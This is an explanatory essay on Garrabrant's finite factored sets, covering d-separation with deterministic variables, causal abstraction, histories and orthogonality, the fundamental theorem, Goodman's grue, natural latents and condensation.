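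D-separation does fail on a slightly larger version of the example. Suppose two rooms have independent temperatures X₁ and X₂, each a node with an arrow to their average Y, and W is an imprecise reading of X₂ alone. Because X₂ = 2Y − X₁, Y and X₁ together determine X₂, so once they are known, W adds no information about X₂. D-separation misses this independence because it counts a node as determined only when its direct causes determine it, and here X₂ is a cause of Y. A modeller could redraw the graph with X₂ as a deterministic effect of X₁ and Y, but the new graph would not show that the two rooms' temperatures are independent.

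This is consistent with the theorem that D-separation is complete, meaning that it finds every independence that holds whatever functions the deterministic nodes compute. The mean is one particular function, and together with all but one of the temperatures it determines the remaining one, which not every function does. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) uses the completeness of D-separation to compare a graph with the one that remains after eliminating a deterministic node. Ignoring the details of the function helps with that comparison.

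Partitions of a set of worlds are particular functions, and they often determine one another in several directions. In Newcomb's problem, any two of the choice, the forecast and the forecast's accuracy determine the third, but a graph without cycles can make only one of them a deterministic effect of the other two. Recent methods have the same limitation. In the bathtub model of 2026, the pressure at the drain is the strength of gravity multiplied by the depth, so those two determine it. Under that paper's separation rule, however, the pressure does not count as determined by them, because it comes before the depth in the causal order.

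Garrabrant and colleagues therefore need a criterion that works for any function of the variables, regardless of what determines what. They propose structural independence, which uses a factorization instead of a graph.

### One graph for each level

Many users of graphs would not put X and Y in the same graph to begin with. Woodward has elsewhere defended a requirement called independent fixability, which says that each variable in a model can be set to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. A vector and its mean fail this requirement, since nobody can set the temperatures to 2 and 4 and their average to 5. On this view, the vector-and-mean example shows only that the modeller combined variables that don't belong in the same model.

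Causal abstraction is a way to study both levels without combining them. The modeller draws one graph for the detailed level and another for the coarse level, then specifies a map from detailed states to coarse ones. In the example, the detailed model is X → Z, where Z is the mean of X plus noise N, and the coarse model is Y → Z, where Z = Y + N. The map replaces the temperatures X with their average Y and leaves the gauge reading Z unchanged.

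The map also has to respect interventions, a condition that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues made precise in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Setting the temperatures to 2 and 4 gives a gauge reading of 3 + N. The matching coarse intervention, setting the average to 3, gives the same reading, so the two models agree. They would not agree if the gauge were closer to the first room and gave it more weight, because temperatures of 2 and 4 would then give a different reading from 4 and 2, although the average is the same. Total cholesterol fails as a coarse variable for the same reason.

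In *Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this framework as a foundation for interpreting neural networks, where researchers ask whether a network's detailed computation implements some simpler algorithm. Having two models and a map is not a problem there, because the researcher wants to compare the two levels.

When the levels cannot appear in one model, though, neither graph can express that the gauge depends on the rooms only through their average, because that fact involves X, Y and Z together. A thermostat that reads the average and heats only the first room is even harder to represent. The coarse model has no variable for the first room. The detailed model can have arrows from every room's earlier temperature to the first room's later one, but its graph does not show that only the average matters. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction keeps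 its models separate from its maps because no single graph can represent such variables faithfully. That claim about graphs holds for ordinary d-separation, but it is too strong if the graph may mark some nodes as deterministic, as D-separation's success with the mean shows.

The loss matters most when a coarse description affects the details it describes. Garrabrant told AXRP that decisions often have this form, since an agent acts on a model of what will happen, and that model is roughly a coarse version of what does happen. An agent reasoning about itself would need both the coarse description and the details in one model. The collection of all partitions of a set of worlds includes both, but the set alone does not determine which partitions are independent or which come first.

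## How a factorization restores structure to a bare set

In a bare set of worlds, the only relation between partitions is that some are finer than others, which has no bearing on causes, times or independence. Swapping the labels of worlds 2 and 3 in Newcomb's problem leaves the choice, {0,1}, {2,3}, unchanged but turns the forecast, {0,2}, {1,3}, into {0,3}, {1,2}, which is the partition by whether the forecast was right. The forecast and its accuracy are therefore interchangeable in the bare set. If one of them comes before the choice and the other doesn't, that difference must come from additional structure.

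A probability distribution would usually distinguish the two, but it gives only frequencies, and two partitions can be independent under one distribution by numerical accident. Garrabrant instead adds a factorization, which is in effect a system of coordinates for the worlds.

### Factorizations

Garrabrant defines a factorization of S as a set of partitions, called factors, such that every choice of one part from each factor picks out exactly one world. No factor may have just one part. For example, the columns and rows of a chessboard form a factorization of its 64 squares, because each column meets each row in a single square. Columns and colours don't form a factorization, because each column contains four squares of each colour. A factored set is a set together with one factorization of it.

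The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to give the number of worlds, and all the parts of a factor have the same size. Four worlds therefore allow either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. Three partitions split four worlds into pairs, and any two of these make a factorization, so there are four factorizations in all:

| Factors | Meaning in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
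| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | The exact payoff |
| {0,1}, {2,3} and {0,2}, {1,3} | The choice and the forecast |
| {0,1}, {2,3} and {0,3}, {1,2} | The choice and the forecast's accuracy |
| {0,2}, {1,3} and {0,3}, {1,2} | The forecast and its accuracy |

The choice, the forecast and the accuracy together do not form a factorization, because they have eight combinations of answers for only four worlds. Some combinations are impossible, such as one-boxing when the forecast was one-boxing and the forecast was wrong.

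A set of six worlds has 61 factorizations and a set of eight has 1,681, but a set of five or seven has only one, because five and seven are prime. The theory can still model a situation with seven outcomes, since S may contain worlds that no observer can tell apart. In the comments under the AI Alignment Forum's transcript of the 2021 talk, Garrabrant gives an example with 16 possible outcomes, in which a coin flip decides whether to roll a six-sided die (heads) or a ten-sided die (tails). His model has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 worlds, because each world also fixes what the other die would have shown. A function maps each world to the outcome an observer would see, so ten worlds map to each heads outcome and six to each tails outcome.

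### History, orthogonality and "before"

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part of the partition the world is in. For example, the eight worlds 000 to 111 can have their three bits as factors. The exclusive-or of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Partition | Parts | History |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | {000, 001, 010, 011}, {100, 101, 110, 111} | First bit |
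| Exclusive-or of the first two bits | {000, 001, 110, 111}, {010, 011, 100, 101} | First and second bits |
| Full world | Each world separately | All three bits |

Neither bit alone determines the exclusive-or, so its history includes both.

For an arbitrary list of variables, there may be no smallest set of this kind. If the list includes X and an exact copy X′, either one settles X, but the sets {X} and {X′} have no members in common, and the empty set does not settle X. A factorization rules this out. Suppose two sets of factors, C and D, each settle a partition. If two worlds s and t agree on every factor that C and D share, we can build a third world u with the values of s on C and the values of t everywhere else. Then u agrees with s on all of C and with t on all of D, so u is in the same part as s and in the same part as t. This puts s and t in the same part, so the shared factors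 settle the partition by themselves. The argument depends on u being one of the worlds, which the definition of a factorization guarantees.

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if the history of Y contains every factor in the history of X, and strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains at least one more factor. The first bit is therefore strictly before the exclusive-or, which is strictly before the full world. No two of these three partitions are orthogonal, because all their histories contain the first bit. The third bit is orthogonal to both the first bit and the exclusive-or.

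According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of the talk, Garrabrant compares a history to a past light cone, the region of space and time that could have influenced an event. If one event can influence another, its past light cone lies inside the other's.

The definitions imply that the history of a common refinement contains exactly the factors in the histories of the partitions it combines. A coarser partition is always before a finer one, though not always strictly. The one-part partition has an empty history, so it is both before and orthogonal to every partition.

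All these relations depend on the factorization. The same eight worlds have another factorization, whose factors are the first bit, the exclusive-or and the third bit. Relative to this one, the exclusive-or is orthogonal to the first bit, and the second bit comes after both because computing it requires both. In the original factorization, though, the second bit came before the exclusive-or.

The factorizations of Newcomb's problem conflict just as much. If the factors are the choice and the forecast, the two are orthogonal and cannot be correlated. If the factors are the choice and the accuracy, the forecast comes after the choice. If they are the forecast and the accuracy, the choice comes after the forecast. If the exact payoff is the only factor, every question with more than one answer has the same history, so none comes strictly before another.

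### Defining "before" by orthogonality

Histories are a convenient way to define "before", but orthogonality is enough. Garrabrant proves that X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If the history of X lies inside the history of Y, a partition that shares no factor with Y can share none with X either. Conversely, suppose the history of X includes a factor b that the history of Y lacks. The factor b is itself a partition whose history contains only b, so it is orthogonal to Y but not to X. In the three-bit example, the second bit is orthogonal to the first bit but not to the exclusive-or, so the exclusive-or is not before the first bit.

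The result requires a comparison with all partitions, or at least with all the factors. Suppose a modeller lists only the first bit, the exclusive-or and the full world. No two of these are orthogonal, so each would count as before the other two. The order appears only when the modeller considers partitions outside the list, such as the second bit.

Garrabrant holds that this way of understanding time is natural and does not depend on the rest of the formalism. If Z is orthogonal to Y, knowing Z does not help in learning about Y. "X is before Y" then means that whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X.

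### Conditional history

New information can connect things that were unrelated, as it does for the cook who sees that there is no flame and can then infer something about the gas from the igniter. To represent this, Garrabrant defines the history of a partition X given an event E, where E is the set of worlds that remain possible. It is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

- any two worlds in E that agree on every factor in H are in the same part of X;
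- for any two worlds in E, the world that has one's values on H and the other's values on the remaining factors is also in E.

If E is the whole of S, the second condition holds automatically, and the result is the ordinary history.

Suppose the factors are two coins, and someone learns that they match, so E contains only HH and TT. The first coin determines its own value, so it satisfies the first condition by itself. But combining the first coin from HH with the second from TT gives HT, which is not in E. The first coin alone fails the second condition, so its history given a match consists of both coins. The second coin has the same history for the same reason, so the coins, which were orthogonal before, are not orthogonal given a match.

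Without the second condition, there would be no smallest set. Among the worlds where the coins match, either coin alone determines how the first coin landed, so the set containing only the first coin and the set containing only the second would both qualify, and they have no element in common.

Partitions X and Y are orthogonal given a partition Z if, for every part z of Z, the history of X given z has no factor in common with the history of Y given z. In the gas grill example, if the flame is at level 2, only one world is possible, with the gas at 2 and the igniter pressed, so all histories are empty. If there is no flame, one possible world has the gas at 1 and the igniter untouched, and another has the gas off and the igniter pressed. Combining the gas setting from the first with the igniter state from the second gives a world with a flame. The gas and the igniter are therefore orthogonal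 given a flame at level 2 but not given no flame, so they are not orthogonal given the partition Flame.

This definition handles the example of the rooms and the gauge, which no graph can represent faithfully by ordinary d-separation. Let the factors be the temperatures X₁ and X₂ and the gauge's noise N, each with finitely many values. Y is the average temperature, and the gauge reads Z = Y + N. The three facts from that example then follow:

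- Given Y, the noise alone settles Z, and the two temperatures settle each other's partitions without the noise, so Z is orthogonal to the temperatures.
- Given both temperatures, Y is constant and has an empty history, so Z is orthogonal to Y.
- With nothing given, the history of Z includes both temperatures, so Z is not orthogonal to them.

The definition also handles the extra gauge W, which reads only the second room and for which D-separation gave the wrong answer. Given Y and X₁, the temperature X₂ is constant, so it is orthogonal to W. This holds whether X₂ is a cause or an effect of Y, because the definition refers only to which worlds remain possible.

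### The fundamental theorem

Histories are a matter of counting and combining, with no probabilities involved. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects them to statistics. A distribution fits a factored set if it makes the factors independent, so that the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of the parts it belongs to, one from each factor. The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits. For all parts x, y and z, this independence means that

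P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

One direction is fairly easy to prove. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and let C be the history of X given z. By the second condition on conditional histories, z contains every combination of an allowed setting of C with an allowed setting of the other factors. So P(z) = c × r, where c is the total probability of the allowed settings of C and r is the total probability of the allowed settings of the other factors. Adding the condition x changes only c, to a smaller number c′, and adding y changes only r, to a smaller r′. The equation becomes c′r × cr′ = c′r′ × cr, which is always true.

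For the other direction, Garrabrant treats the probabilities of the factors' parts as unknowns, so that each event has a polynomial. If the first coin lands heads with probability h₁ and tails with probability t₁, and the second with h₂ and t₂, the event that they match has the polynomial h₁h₂ + t₁t₂. Independence of the two coins given a match would require, for the case of heads,

h₁h₂ × h₁h₂ = h₁h₂ × (h₁h₂ + t₁t₂)

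This is true only if h₁h₂t₁t₂ = 0, meaning at least one coin always lands the same way. Any other pair of coins is dependent given a match, so in some distributions that fit, the coins are not independent given a match.

The general proof uses the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into prime components in only one way. The steps are as follows:

1. Independence in every distribution that fits makes the equation hold for all positive values of the unknowns, so its two sides are the same polynomial.
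2. The polynomial of z breaks into one prime component for each group of factors that learning z ties together. For the matching coins there is one group, and h₁h₂ + t₁t₂ does not break down further.
3. Suppose that some factor b belongs to both conditional histories, and let p be the prime component for the group containing b. Since p divides the polynomial of z, it divides the right side of the equation, and so it divides the left side too.
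4. A prime component that divides a product divides one of the terms. It follows that p divides the polynomial of "x and z" for every part x, or that of "y and z" for every part y.
5. In the case of x, each part of X then restricts only factors outside the group. Anyone who knows z can therefore settle X without b, which contradicts the assumption that b is in the history of X given z. The case of y is the same.

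The theorem refers to every distribution because partitions that are not orthogonal can still be independent in some distributions. For example, the first bit and the exclusive-or are independent if the second bit is a fair coin, since the exclusive-or is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is. But if the second bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the exclusive-or is 1 with probability 0.6 when the first bit is 0 and 0.4 when the first bit is 1. Such coincidental independence has probability zero if the factors' probabilities are picked at random from a continuous range, because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

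The probabilities of a fair coin are not picked at random, however, and symmetrical cases are a known weakness of the framework. If the four worlds of Newcomb's problem are equally likely, then the choice, the forecast and whether the forecast is correct are independent in pairs, but no factorization makes all three pairs orthogonal. A partition orthogonal to two others is also orthogonal to their common refinement, so the choice would have to be orthogonal to the full world and therefore to itself, which is impossible. Garrabrant calls the uniform distribution on four worlds a major obstacle to using the framework for probabilities of logical statements.

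In 2024 Garrabrant and five co-authors proved a more general theorem, about structural independence in factored space models. It includes the classical theorem about d-separation as a special case.

### From a causal graph to a factored space

Any causal graph can be converted into a factored space. The simplest interesting case is A → B with two-valued nodes, where A could be whether a patient takes a drug and B whether the patient recovers. A becomes one factor. B needs two factors, B₀ for its value if A is 0 and B₁ for its value if A is 1. These three two-valued factors give eight worlds, written here in the order A, B₀, B₁, but an observer sees only A and B.

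| Observed outcome | Worlds that produce it |
|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 000, 001 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 010, 011 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 100, 110 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 101, 111 |

The two worlds in each row differ only in what would have happened to B if A had been different. The history of A is just A. The history of B contains all three factors, because B depends on B₀ when A is 0 and on B₁ when A is 1. A is therefore strictly before B, as the arrow implies.

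The conversion does not restrict the observable statistics. If 30 per cent of patients recover without the drug and 70 per cent with it, B₀ is 1 with probability 0.3 and B₁ is 1 with probability 0.7. The graph B → A converts in the same way and can match the same data, but it puts B before A. The conversion therefore preserves the direction the modeller drew and provides no evidence for it.

It does add an assumption about cases that nobody can observe, because B₀ and B₁ are separate factors and so must be independent. In the drug example, this means that knowing a patient would recover with the drug gives no information about whether the same patient would recover without it. That is implausible, since healthier patients are more likely to recover either way. No trial can check it directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without. A modeller who dislikes the assumption can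 combine B₀ and B₁ into one factor with four parts, which keeps the same eight worlds and still puts A before B.

In larger graphs, each node contributes one factor for every combination of its direct causes' values. One node is before another exactly when a path along the arrows leads from the first to the second, and d-separation between nodes becomes conditional orthogonality. The number of worlds grows quickly, since a two-valued node with three two-valued causes contributes eight two-valued factors, which multiply the number of worlds by 256.

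### Effects that lose information

The agreement between arrows and "before" depends on each effect having a factor of its own. When an effect is an exact function of its cause and leaves out some of the cause's information, the order reverses. A commenter called cousin_it raised this under the Alignment Forum's transcript with an example in which Bob looks inside ten sealed envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them. If the contents of the envelopes are the factors, the history of Alice's knowledge contains three factors and the history of Bob's contains ten. Alice's knowledge is then strictly before Bob's, even though Bob told her.

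*From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets*, a post on translating between the two frameworks, describes the same feature as a major departure from graphs: "no information is allowed to be lost".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that the reversal disappears if Alice gets the contents wrong in at least one possible world. Her knowledge then depends on a further factor, such as whether she misheard, that is not in Bob's history. This is the same fix as adding worlds in which one of two calculators fails, and it has the same drawback. Whether Bob's knowledge comes before Alice's depends on whether the modeller includes a mistake that may never happen.

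Garrabrant accepted the result. He said that cases like this are part of why he speaks of time rather than causality, and that the information in Alice's knowledge really is before the information in Bob's. This is another instance of variable non-realism. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant said he had no great answer, though he offered the point about what is useless for learning.

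X is before Y if Y depends on everything that X depends on. This relation is easier to defend as a claim about sources of dependence than as a claim about time. It matches the causal order in models where every effect has some noise of its own, which includes most practical causal models. It can fail to do so when a model contains exact summaries, the variables that Garrabrant most wanted to include.

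### Whether factors are variables under another name

One objection is that Garrabrant rejects a given list of variables and then brings one back as factors. Christiano's description of the framework, in the highest-rated comment on the Alignment Forum transcript, supports this objection. Christiano writes that a causal graph with N nodes is really a model with 2N variables, because each node also has a noise variable. A node's value is a function of its noise and its direct causes. The factored-set framework keeps the independent noise variables, lets everything observable be any function of them, and drops the graph. In the drug example, the factor A is the noise of node A, and B₀ and B₁ together are the noise of node B.

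Christiano later called the contrast between factored sets and variables "basically a red herring", and thought the choice between worlds and variables as fundamental was largely a matter of taste. Kumar notes in *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary* that the set S is unimportant because one can generate it from the factors. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of the talk, Garrabrant had described the relationship between the set and its factors as "somewhat loopy", since one can start with the set and divide it up or start with the factors and multiply them.

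Factors differ from the variables that a user of graphs begins with, because those variables can depend on one another. In the drug example, the analyst starts with the variables A and B, and B is not a factor. Garrabrant warns in a footnote that he uses "factorize" both for dividing a situation into variables and for his own construction, and that only the construction requires independence.

The other reply is that Pearl's method takes its list of variables as given, while in Garrabrant's the reasoner also has to find the factorization. Many factorizations may fit the data, and the reasoner may then accept only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Every factorization gives each partition a history, so a variable that nobody thought of in advance already has a place in the order.

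Christiano thought the framework was more than a change of notation. If everything observable is a function of independent noise, a graph has arrows from the noise to the observations and none between the observations, so its paths don't show how the observations are ordered. He considered history the most natural way to recover something like causal structure in such a model.

The objection still applies to anyone who writes down a factorization by hand, as in the examples of the bits, the coins and the drug. That modeller assumes at least as much as someone who lists variables, and also assumes that the factors are independent. The definitions of history, orthogonality and "before" require a factorization, so the theory of time starts from a factored set, and only the theory of inference starts from a bare one. Usually nothing about the set indicates which factorization to use. In a comment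 on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, Garrabrant conceded that a large computation has "an obnoxious number of factorizations", and that they all give different definitions of "before".

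## Treating every coarse-graining alike, and what singles some out

A world model that counts every partition as a variable might treat them alike in any of three ways:

- any partition can appear in any relation that the model uses, such as "finer than", "orthogonal to" or "before";
- coarse and fine descriptions of the same thing, such as a gas's temperature and the motions of its molecules, belong to one model;
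- no partition is more natural than another at the outset.

On a bare set of worlds, all three hold, because relabelling the worlds can turn any partition into any other with parts of the same sizes. The one restriction is that a factor's parts must be equal in size, so only 4 of the 15 partitions in Newcomb's problem can be factors. The question "Does the agent leave with nothing?" separates one world from three, so it cannot be a factor unless the modeller adds worlds.

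Fixing a factorization gives every partition a history, so the model can still relate any two partitions, coarse or fine. But it also makes some partitions more natural than others. In an AXRP interview, Garrabrant called the factors a "preferred basis" and compared them to prime numbers, because only constants come strictly before a factor.

The preference does not apply within a factor. If a die roll is one factor with six parts, "is it even?" is exactly as basic as the roll itself.

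### Blue and grue

Garrabrant's example is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. He calls it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, borrowing a word from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose the symbol is 1 with probability 0.6 and, independently, blue with probability 0.7.

| Symbol | Grue? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | yes | 0.42 |
| Green 1 | no | 0.18 |
| Blue 0 | no | 0.28 |
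| Green 0 | yes | 0.12 |

The probability of grue is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. Grue and number are dependent, since the probability of a grue 1 is 0.42 and independence would make it 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.324. Grue and colour are also dependent, since the probability of a grue blue symbol is 0.42 and independence would make it 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.378.

Someone who describes the symbols by number and grue will find a correlation between the two that needs explaining. They can remove it by defining a variable that is true of grue 1s and of 0s that are not grue. This variable is "blue", and it is independent of the number. Garrabrant suggested on the AXRP podcast that the individual neurons of a neural network may be like grue, a mixture of more basic quantities that researchers have mistaken for the natural units.

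### Inferring which partitions come first

Garrabrant proves that number comes strictly before grue, using bits instead of symbols. The proof has two assumptions about orthogonality. Number is orthogonal to colour, and colour is not orthogonal to itself, which means only that it is not constant. It goes as follows:

1. Colour and grue together settle the number, so every factor in the history of number is in the history of colour or the history of grue.
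2. Number and colour have no factor in common, so the whole history of number lies inside the history of grue.
3. By the same argument with number and colour exchanged, the whole history of colour lies inside the history of grue.
4. Colour is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to the history of grue but not to the history of number, so number is strictly before grue.

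If number is not constant either, colour is strictly before grue too. The proof never uses the correlation between number and grue.

An observer has to infer the assumptions from frequencies. This works only if the distribution comes from independent factors and the independence of number and colour is not a coincidence. On AXRP, Garrabrant advised treating every independence in the data as orthogonality and checking whether the results contradict one another. He said this makes most sense for a trial that someone can repeat many times. In this example, a few hundred symbols would usually be enough to show that grue depends on both number and colour. But no finite sample can show that number and colour are exactly independent, which the proof assumes.

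### Distinctions the observer cannot see

The factored set that produced the data may contain differences that never appear in the observed outcomes, like the roll of the unused die in Garrabrant's 120-world example. Garrabrant defines a factored set model as a factored set together with a function from its worlds to observable outcomes. One partition of the outcomes comes before another only if it does so in every model that fits the known facts about orthogonality. The proof about grue holds in every such model, because colour and grue together determine the number, whatever unobserved differences the model contains.

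A second example in the same paper needs such hidden differences if the probabilities are unequal. Translated to the symbols, it adds a light that comes on with probability 0.9 if the symbol is grue and 0.2 otherwise. An observer can distinguish eight outcomes, two for each symbol. A suitable model has three factors: the number, the colour and the condition of the light. The light is stuck on with probability 0.2, stuck off with probability 0.1, and responds to grue with probability 0.7. The model therefore has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 worlds. An observer who sees a grue symbol and a lit light can't tell whether the light is responding or stuck on.

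The light comes on for 69 per cent of 1s and 41 per cent of 0s, and for 62 per cent of blue symbols and 48 per cent of green ones. Once someone knows whether the symbol is grue, neither its number nor its colour gives any more information about the light. If these facts reflect orthogonality, Garrabrant's proof shows that grue is strictly before the light in every model. The main step shows that, for some setting of the factors outside the history of grue, grue alone determines whether the light is on. Any factor that can change grue can therefore change the light, so the history of the light contains the whole history of grue. It also contains at least one other factor, because the light still varies once grue is known.

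Grue is therefore less basic than number or colour, but knowing whether the symbol is grue is enough to predict the light. Garrabrant claims only that being basic is part of what makes a concept good.

Garrabrant also suggests that an observer might infer order without any independence. The twelve-world model has four adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over eight outcomes has seven, so a distribution that fits the twelve-world model is some evidence for it.

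The two examples are proofs of concept, and the paper gives no general method. A single model in which X is not before Y shows that the order does not follow from the data. But nobody knew an upper bound on the size of the models one must check before concluding that it does follow, and Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always settle the question.

### Equal probabilities

If p is the probability of a 1 and q the probability of blue, the dependence between number and grue is

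P(grue and 1) − P(grue) × P(1) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This is zero when q = 0.5, for any p. Swapping p and q gives the formula for colour and grue, which is zero when p = 0.5.

| | P(1) = 0.6, P(blue) = 0.7 | P(1) = 0.6, P(blue) = 0.5 | P(1) = 0.5, P(blue) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and colour | independent | independent | independent |
| Number and grue | dependent | independent | independent |
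| Colour and grue | dependent | dependent | independent |

If blue and green are equally likely, the data no longer distinguish colour from grue, because a factorization into number and colour fits them and so does one into number and grue. If 0 and 1 are equally likely too, any two of the three partitions give a factorization that fits, so the data don't single out any of the three.

An observer who treats all these independences as orthogonality reaches the same contradiction as with four equally likely worlds in Newcomb's problem. Orthogonality obeys composition, the rule that a partition orthogonal to two others is orthogonal to their common refinement, but independence does not. The contradiction arises even when only blue has probability 0.5, because colour and grue together determine the number. Adding hidden worlds doesn't remove it, because composition holds in every factored set.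 The observer at least learns that something is wrong, because no model fits.

In this example, only a probability of one half causes trouble. The remarks that Garrabrant and Filan made on the AXRP podcast are too strong for it, since 0.6 and 0.7 are also rational and cause none. Garrabrant said that his framework and Pearl's do not "believe in rational probabilities", and Filan added that the theory might exclude every probability a computer could assign, because a computer can output only computable numbers. But a reasoner with no reason to favour either of two answers will often give each a probability of one half, and an embedded agent that has not finished a calculation is in that position.

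As a remedy, Garrabrant proposes adding symmetries to a factored set. A modeller would specify which factors, or which parts of a factor, can be swapped without changing the probabilities. For five bits, an ordinary factored set requires only that the bits be independent. If any two positions can be swapped, the bits must also have the same probability of being 1. If 0 and 1 can be swapped as well, that probability must be one half, which would be a coincidence in an ordinary factored set.

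He had not worked this out in 2021, though of the extensions he listed, it was the one he most expected to pursue himself. He warned that the fundamental theorem would not carry over directly. It fails for the symbols because, with swaps for both number and colour, number and grue are independent in every permitted distribution even though their histories overlap. Symmetry would also explain the equal probabilities without making colour more basic than grue, since a model built on number and grue, with the corresponding swaps, permits exactly the same distribution.

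### Goodman's riddle and the choice of causal variables

Goodman's own version of grue, from 1955, involves time. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) restates it by calling an object grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements differ about emeralds that nobody has yet observed.

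Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Garrabrant's symbols have the same symmetry, since "blue" and "grue" can each be defined from the other together with number.

Inference with factored sets breaks the symmetry only when the data include all the combinations. In Goodman's case, every observation comes from before the date, so the variable that corresponds to Garrabrant's number is constant in the data, and green and grue make the same partition of everything anyone has seen. The method therefore solves only the easier problem of choosing between descriptions of a situation that the observer has already sampled fully, and leaves the original riddle unsolved.

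*Counterfactuals and Grue* discusses a popular answer to Goodman, that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. In a factored set, this answer depends on the factors. If they are colour and time of observation, changing the time leaves the colour alone and changes whether the emerald is grue, but if they are grue and time of observation, changing the time leaves grue alone and changes the colour. The answer therefore assumes a preference for colour over grue.

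A similar problem arises in the study of causation. Spirtes showed in 2007 that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that there is no "correct" set. Frederick Eberhardt's *Green and grue causal variables* extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It then examines whether possible interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help choose between the sets. When the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, simplicity favours colour over grue, because the graph of number and grue needs an arrow that the graph of number and colour does not. When blue has probability 0.5, neither graph needs an arrow, so simplicity favours neither.

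Contrived partitions also cause trouble for definitions of causation. Stephen Yablo proposed that one event causes another if the second depends on the first while some feature of the situation stays fixed. Suppose someone sneezes and a window breaks. If we hold fixed that the two events match, meaning that both happen or neither does, the window would not have broken without the sneeze, so the sneeze counts as a cause. Yablo recognized the problem. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes the general construction and objects that it is unclear what a model must include to show that one event is "more natural" than another. A factorization gives a partial answer. If the sneeze and the breakage are factors, whether they match depends on both and is less basic than either, but the choice of factors still needs justification.

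### How many partitions there are

A set of eight worlds has 4,140 partitions. Ten two-valued variables, enough for a modest causal graph, give 1,024 worlds, and the number of partitions of those worlds has nearly 2,000 digits. Garrabrant called it "obnoxiously huge" and suggested this as one reason his framework has so few pictures.

Nobody has to list all these partitions. Ten factors allow only 1,024 different histories, and a partition's history is enough to decide whether it is orthogonal to another partition or before it. The drawback is that huge numbers of partitions have the same history. When three two-valued factors generate eight worlds, the partitions divide up like this:

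| Factors in the history | Number of partitions |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 3 |
| Two | 36 |
| All three | 4,100 |

About 99 per cent of the partitions depend on all three factors, and none of these partitions is strictly before another. They include useful summaries, such as how many of the three bits are 1, along with thousands of arbitrary groupings. Similarly, if the factors are the states of a gas's molecules, the gas's temperature depends on all of them. So does any grouping of those states contrived to involve every molecule, so the factorization gives no basis for preferring temperature to such a grouping.

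As a rough criterion for choosing among coarse-grainings, Garrabrant suggests that Y is a good abstraction of a more detailed X if, once an agent knows Y, the rest of X is irrelevant to everything the agent cares about. By this standard, grue is a good abstraction for an agent that cares only about the light. Two more recent theories are attempts to identify summaries that are good no matter what the agent cares about.

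### Natural latents

A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself directly observed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must make the two observations independent given its value, a condition they call mediation. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

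Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines it. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. To see why redundancy is sufficient, suppose the value of Bob's latent is known. The two observations are then independent, yet each determines Alice's latent. Her latent is therefore independent of itself, so it must be constant once Bob's is known, which means that Bob's latent determines it.

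Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the first observation as his latent, since nothing can be correlated with it once its value is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first observation and, by the same argument, of the second.

Any two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other, so they make the same partition, ignoring worlds of probability zero. Redundancy makes the latent coarser than both observations, and mediation makes it the finest such partition. An exact natural latent is thus what Shannon called common information, in the special case where nothing else connects the observations.

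Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be determined from either portion. Given the temperature, the details of one portion provide no information about the other. The criteria for a natural latent therefore favor temperature over a contrived grouping of the molecules' states. The factorization could not make this distinction.

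The theorems also allow for small errors. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the choice and the forecast have no common information, so there is no exact natural latent. But if the two choices are equally likely, the forecast leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the choice, so the choice itself is a natural latent to within that amount.

Natural latents don't distinguish blue from grue, though. If two cameras photograph the same symbol, and each picture has its own random scratches, the natural latent is the whole symbol, including both its number and its colour. Colour and grue are both coarse-grainings of it, and the theory doesn't rank them.

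### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) divides a latent variable into smaller pieces. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the theory covers natural latents as a special case. The theory starts with a list of observations, called the given variables. A modeller assigns each piece of information a scope, the set of observations it is about. Every observation must be recoverable from the pieces whose scopes include it.

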